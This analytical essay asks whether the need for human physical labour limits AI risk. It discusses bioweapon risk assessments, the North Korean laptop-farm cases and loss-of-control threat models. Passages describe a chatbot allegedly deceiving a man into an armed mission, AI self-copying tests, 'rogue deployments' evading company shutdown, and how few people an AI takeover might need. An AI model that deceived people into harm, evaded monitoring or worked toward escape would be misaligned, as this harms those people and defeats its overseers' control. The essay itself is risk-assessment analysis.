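If the family's account is accurate, a chatbot got a man to travel a long way, armed, to a place it had chosen. No client on RentAHuman is known to have gotten anyone to do anything close to that. But it took weeks of conversation with someone in distress, and a system that bases its directions on invented facts will waste even a devoted follower's effort.

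Gavalas was not an unwitting intermediary in the usual sense either, because he allegedly knew the mission was violent but had a false belief about why it was necessary. Deceiving someone this deeply is much harder than leaving them uninformed. It is impossible to estimate how often it succeeds from one case, especially since people who dismiss a chatbot's instructions do not end up in court records.

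### Laptops in a spare room

The best comparison for judging whether people work reliably over years is a scheme in which humans did the hiring. North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities. A new employer usually posts a laptop to the worker's supposed home, so the scheme needs somebody at an American address to receive the machine, plug it in and keep it running while the real worker connects from abroad. Receiving deliveries and installing equipment are two of the physical-presence steps that robots still do badly.

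Christina Chapman did this work from her home in Arizona from October 2020 until October 2023, when investigators searched the house and seized more than 90 laptops. She also posted 49 devices abroad. When the US Justice Department announced her sentence in July 2025, it said the scheme had affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. She pleaded guilty to fraud, identity theft and money laundering charges, and the court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

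According to her indictment, a stranger contacted her through LinkedIn and asked her to be the American face of a company. She later wrote to her contacts that she could go to federal prison for falsifying federal documents, so she knew at least part of the work was criminal, and she carried on. The charges did not depend on her knowing that the workers were North Korean.

Three other men pleaded guilty in November 2025 to a similar fraud that ran from 2019 to 2022. They lent their identities to remote workers and kept the employers' laptops at home. The Justice Department said they knew the workers were outside the United States. Two of them took drug tests for the workers, which no machine could have done because the employer required a particular person to show up.

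Unlike a stranger doing one errand, all four had the same clients for years, did tasks that hardly changed, and had a reason not to go to the police because they were guilty themselves. These cases probably overstate how reliable such helpers usually are, because somebody who refused on the first day or quit after a week would rarely be prosecuted. On the other hand, the people who have hosted laptops the longest may never have been caught. Human organisers recruited and managed all four, and an AI agent would need to keep up that relationship for just as long.

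### Success before a report

An unreliable worker delays a client, but one who goes to the police can end the plan. Suppose a client hires one person after another for the same errand. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and leads to a report with probability q. If neither happens, the client tries again.

The chance of success on the first attempt is p. Success on the second attempt requires the first to have produced neither a success nor a report, so its chance is (1 − p − q) × p. For the third attempt the chance is (1 − p − q)² × p, and so on. Adding up all of these gives the chance that success comes before a report:

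p / (p + q)

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, the client's chance of success is 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds, even though four attempts in five fail. If q rises to 0.4 and the workers are just as reliable, the chance falls to 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Without more reporting, p would have to fall to 0.05 to lower the chance that far.

If nobody ever reports the errand, reliability affects only how long the client has to wait. Even workers who succeed one time in a hundred will eventually get it done if the client can afford to keep hiring. Reporting can therefore matter more than reliability, and the failures on RentAHuman are less reassuring than they look because most of them only delay the client.

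Reporting matters even more when a harm pathway has several hired steps. If a plan needs five errands in a row and a report at any of them stops it, the client completes all five 13% of the time when q is 0.1 and 0.4% of the time when q is 0.4.

However, q should count only reports that lead somebody to act in time. If 40% of attempts produce a report but the police or the marketplace follow up on only a quarter of them, q is 0.1 and the client again has a two-thirds chance. The 38 flags on Gavalas's account would be an example of reports that should not count, if the complaint is right that nobody looked at them. The formula also assumes that the client makes one attempt at a time and that a report takes effect at once. A report that arrives after the errand is finished can help stop only the later steps.

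Nobody has measured q for people hired by AI agents. The seven errands provide no evidence about it because they were harmless, so there was nothing to report. Rogers published an article about the flowers but never contacted the authorities.

The laptop cases allow a very rough guess about people who help knowingly. If Chapman's three years were typical, the chance of discovery would be about one in 36 each month. A client whose plan had a 20% chance of succeeding each month would then succeed before discovery about 88% of the time. This estimate may not apply to innocent couriers because, unlike Chapman, they would have no reason to keep quiet if they noticed something wrong.

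## What risk assessments can conclude from the need for people

Nobody has measured how often people who work for AI agents would go to the police, but companies and governments still have to judge how dangerous each new model is. They can argue that the risk is low because a harm pathway requires physical work that the model cannot do. Assessors make this argument cautiously about biological weapons, and much less often about AI systems that escape human control.

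### Biological weapons

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, leading models now match or beat experts on many written tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But the effect on actual risk is very uncertain, partly because of "material barriers to weapons production". Some experts think beginners would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. The report gives no estimate of how much these obstacles lower the risk. Better evidence is hard to get because testing AI help on a real weapon might break a treaty or a national security law. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

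NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically do remains "a significant constraint". This too is expert opinion. The experts noted that cloud labs can automate particular procedures but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does. AutoDNA is more flexible, but it is one university team's research platform that outsiders can't rent.

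*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". The barriers it lists include laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and the need to test whether a design works. It calls them weaker partly because of dishonest insiders, compromised supply chains and suppliers that don't check their customers. These problems are real, but they may have existed for years, so they are poor evidence that the barriers are getting weaker. The report also argues that language models can help people troubleshoot laboratory work and can replace know-how that once took decades to acquire, which is better evidence of a trend. Active Site's trial found little sign of this among beginners in 2025, although newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled its participants.

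Governments could also strengthen the barriers. The Belfer Center recommends a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers, a register of owners and a record of each resale. An assessor who treats the physical step as a fixed obstacle would miss the effect of such a law, or of its repeal.

### What companies test before a release

A system card describes a developer's tests and safeguards for a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Opus 5 passes this threshold, so it assumes that the model does. It relies on safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests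 and protection against theft of the model, and believes that these keep the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible".

Anthropic's conclusion about CB-1 therefore doesn't depend on beginners failing at lab work. Anthropic has also argued that an advanced model might become a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge". OpenAI took a similar precaution in 2025, when it added safeguards to GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that they were needed.

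A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons of this kind. The definition concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Such a team already has laboratories and staff, so the difficulty of ordinary bench work is not evidence that a model falls short of CB-2.

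Anthropic judged that Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. It used only automated tests, not trials of people working with the model, because it considered Opus 5 less capable than its earlier Mythos 5. The two models scored about equally on those tests, so the claim that Opus 5 is less capable depends on other evidence. In one comparison, each model had to run a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second. Three runs of one project are weak evidence, and they tested research judgement, not physical work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on another model, urges the company to run more tests with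 people and to commission independent risk assessments.

OpenAI has tried to test practical know-how with written questions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark for which scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used. They invented realistic mistakes, described the failed results and asked what had gone wrong. Astra answered 48.4% of the 156 questions correctly, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused. Among 12 experts who took the test, the 80th percentile score was 36.4%.

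That is strong evidence that models have some tacit knowledge, at least the kind an expert can put into a question. But whoever wrote the question had already noticed that the experiment failed and described the failure in an expert's words, which a beginner may be unable to do. Many people in Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image.

OpenAI used four tests built on unpublished laboratory data to check for a more dangerous level of ability, which it calls Critical. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein called SHP2 would affect its function. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and it also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI set the new thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary, so its conclusion combines measurement with judgement.

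In all four tests, people had already done the experiments and the model only predicted the results. Prediction can still affect the physical step by reducing trial and error, as OpenAI expects it to. If one design in 100 works, a laboratory would need 100 tests on average to find a working one. If a model's predictions raised the success rate to one in ten, the laboratory would need only ten tests on average, though a person would still have to do them.

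### AI systems that run without permission

Physical presence plays little part in assessments of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists seven abilities that might let an AI system escape human control, such as planning, deception, persuasion and making copies of itself. None is physical, though an AI system could persuade people to do physical tasks for it. The list is not meant to be complete. But the sceptics whom the report describes argue that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch it, rather than that AI lacks a body.

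This may be reasonable in some scenarios. The report warns about AI systems with access to energy grids and cloud computing, where a command sent over a network has physical effects. No one has to visit the site because engineers have already connected the equipment.

The need for people appears more clearly in tests of whether models can copy themselves to new computers and keep running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave seven models 20 types of task that such copying might involve. On 15 of these, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeded on only 7% of tries would meet this standard if the tries were independent. The models could handle cryptocurrency payments and navigate the websites of companies that rent out computers. But they completely failed a customer identity check, which suggests that they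 would struggle to use ordinary banks "without human enablers".

The models lacked a legal identity here, which a person could supply from anywhere. The result also comes from models that are now old. A chart of self-copying tasks in the International AI Safety Report 2026 covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, and GPT-4o, released in 2024.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use and monitor them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in use at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR also judged, as quoted by Futurism, that agents from February and March 2026 could not have kept a large rogue deployment going against "a high-priority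 effort by the company to shut it down", but warned that this could change quickly.

A rogue deployment on a company's own computers would need people to keep the power on and replace broken parts. People there already do this work and would continue as long as they didn't know about it, so the AI system would have unwitting intermediaries without recruiting anyone. Dependence on people protects against such a deployment only if somebody finds the rogue agents and the company can cut them off, so METR's attention to monitoring and shutdown makes sense.

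### How many people AI needs

An AI system that had to survive after people turned against it would be in a much weaker position. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many cooperative people it would need, although Lee accepts in passing Cotra's guess of tens of millions for today's systems. Neither has counted. Cotra wants someone to map every mine, factory and power plant in the supply chain and work out how many of their workers could die today without affecting the AI systems.

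She thinks the number might one day fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the physical work and people doing the remaining odd jobs, as they do in highly automated factories. Lee rejects a figure that low because the work is spread across many places. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, cut down trees and work in mines, and a thousand people in one town could not do all of this. He is unsure whether the number is millions or hundreds of millions.

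Suppose, for illustration, that 40 million people sustain AI now and the total amount of work stays the same. If machines took over 99% of the work, 400,000 people would still be needed. At 99.9% the number would be 40,000, and at 99.99% it would be 4,000. Cotra's figure of thousands would therefore require machines to do about 99.99% of the work.

Lee's argument about places implies that the number could stay higher than that. Suppose the supply chain has 20,000 sites and each must have one person on hand day and night. Covering one post all week takes about five people, so the sites would need about 100,000 people, however little each of them does. But if every site could wait a few days for help, a travelling crew of two might look after ten sites, and 4,000 people would be enough. Whether a mine or a power station can wait depends on how often its machines fail and how much it has stored.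 Nobody has worked this out for the AI supply chain.

The number of people needed also depends on which parts of the economy AI would have to keep, and for how long. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that an economy devoted to building robots would mostly need people in heavy industry and could do without waiters, teachers, lawyers and most other service workers. This helps Cotra's case, because a supply chain that serves only machines is much smaller than a whole economy. It helps less with Lee's examples, since miners would still be needed. Existing computers could run for some time with only electricity and repairs, but replacing them would eventually require mines and chip factories.

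Cotra worries that an AI takeover might need the help of only a small number of people. Forty million people are about one in 200 of everyone alive, and it would be very hard to coerce or persuade that many without others noticing. A thousand people are one in eight million, and if their help were enough, everyone else's refusal would no longer stop a takeover.

Needing only a small number of people can also make the AI system more fragile. If only a thousand specialists could keep the chip factories running, a few dozen who refused might halt them. Their refusal would not have this effect if the AI system could replace a specialist with almost anyone.

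### Untrained people with cameras and earpieces

Cotra put this case to Lee when she asked about unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces. The AI system would receive the worker's camera feed, have the manual for the machine and tell the worker what to do next. The worker would supply hands, balance and a sense of touch. Lee thinks that running a society this way would take tens of millions of people, but would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost.

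Having an AI system guide a human worker avoids some of the problems that hold robots back. Brooks's complaint that nobody can record touch matters less when a person is holding the tool. But the AI system still can't feel whether a bolt is tight, so it must ask the worker, and an untrained worker may not know how tight it should feel. Some skills would still take practice. The AI system would save the most time where the worker's main difficulty was knowing what to do next.

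No published trial seems to have tested how much skill live guidance from a recent model can replace. A useful experiment would give the same harmless repair job to three groups: untrained people guided live through a camera and earpiece, untrained people with written advice from the same model, and trained technicians. The results could show how much skill the guidance replaced and which mistakes the model did not detect.

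If live guidance worked well, an assessor could conclude less from a shortage of experts. A technician who quits can stop a project when training a replacement takes two years. With live guidance, the step would still need a person, but any adult could put on the headset and take over the next morning, so the project would lose only a day.

### One person or a workforce

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because people can't agree on what counts as AGI. She told Lee that weaker milestones, such as the number of people needed, would probably matter more to policymakers. Even these are of little use for assessing misuse. A malicious user doesn't need AI that could survive without 40 million workers, because other people already mine the copper, run the power stations and deliver the parcels. That user may need only one capable person for a few weeks, and could be that person.

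The opposite mistake is also possible. Active Site's results are evidence about whether beginners with AI can do some laboratory tasks, but not about whether AI could maintain a power grid. Even a trial in which every beginner succeeded would not show that AI was close to independence. An assessor who finds one pathway blocked by physical work still has to examine the other separately.

An AI system acting alone doesn't always need a workforce either. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency seems necessary for AI to cause human extinction. This is true for a system that wants to outlast people and plans well enough to do so, but the need for self-sufficiency wouldn't restrain a system that was indifferent to its own survival or wrongly believed it could manage alone. Many catastrophes would also leave enough people alive to keep the computers running, so a system that caused one might need help with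 only a few steps.

### A record for each physical step

An assessor could keep a short record for each physical-presence step instead of just writing "it still needs people". That phrase is too vague to support a judgement about risk, and readers can't tell from it when it has stopped being true. The three entries below use evidence on harmless versions of the work.

| Step | Who could do it | Skill and knowledge needed | Machine alternative | Evidence and date | What would reopen the judgement |
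|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a parcel | Almost anyone who can be at the address and give the right name | No skill and no knowledge of the purpose | A robot might fetch a box left on the step | Mostly judgement, with robot tests from 2025 and 2026 | Couriers stop requiring a person, or robots can reliably answer unfamiliar doors |
| Connecting a server | Anyone who may enter the room | Little skill, given spoken instructions, and no knowledge of the purpose | None shown in an unprepared building | GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug in 2026 | A robot connects several kinds of cable in a cramped, unfamiliar machine |
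| Joining pieces of DNA | Trained biologists, and about one in six beginners with AI | Bench skill, a workable plan and the ability to recognise a correct result | An automated laboratory whose staff see the request | Active Site's trial, with models from mid-2025 | A trial with current models or live camera guidance, or a cheap robot that can use ordinary instruments |

Each record should name the pathway it belongs to, because the pathway affects who could do the step. A malicious user can receive their own parcel, while an AI system acting alone has to find someone to receive it. In a pathway to lasting independence, the assessor also has to record how many people the step needs, how often, and in how many places.

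The entry should give the dates of the test and the model, not the date of the report that cites them. If there was no test, it should say whose judgement it rests on.

The last column matters most when a result is unwelcome, because an assessor who has decided in advance that a certain trial result would reopen the question will find it harder to explain that result away. The condition for reopening the question should also be one that an outsider could observe, since a developer may have reasons not to look. Anthropic says it may skip demanding studies, such as trials with people, for a model that doesn't push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This can be sensible for each release, but after several such releases, a judgement about what people can do with AI's help may rest on a trial of a model that nobody uses any more.
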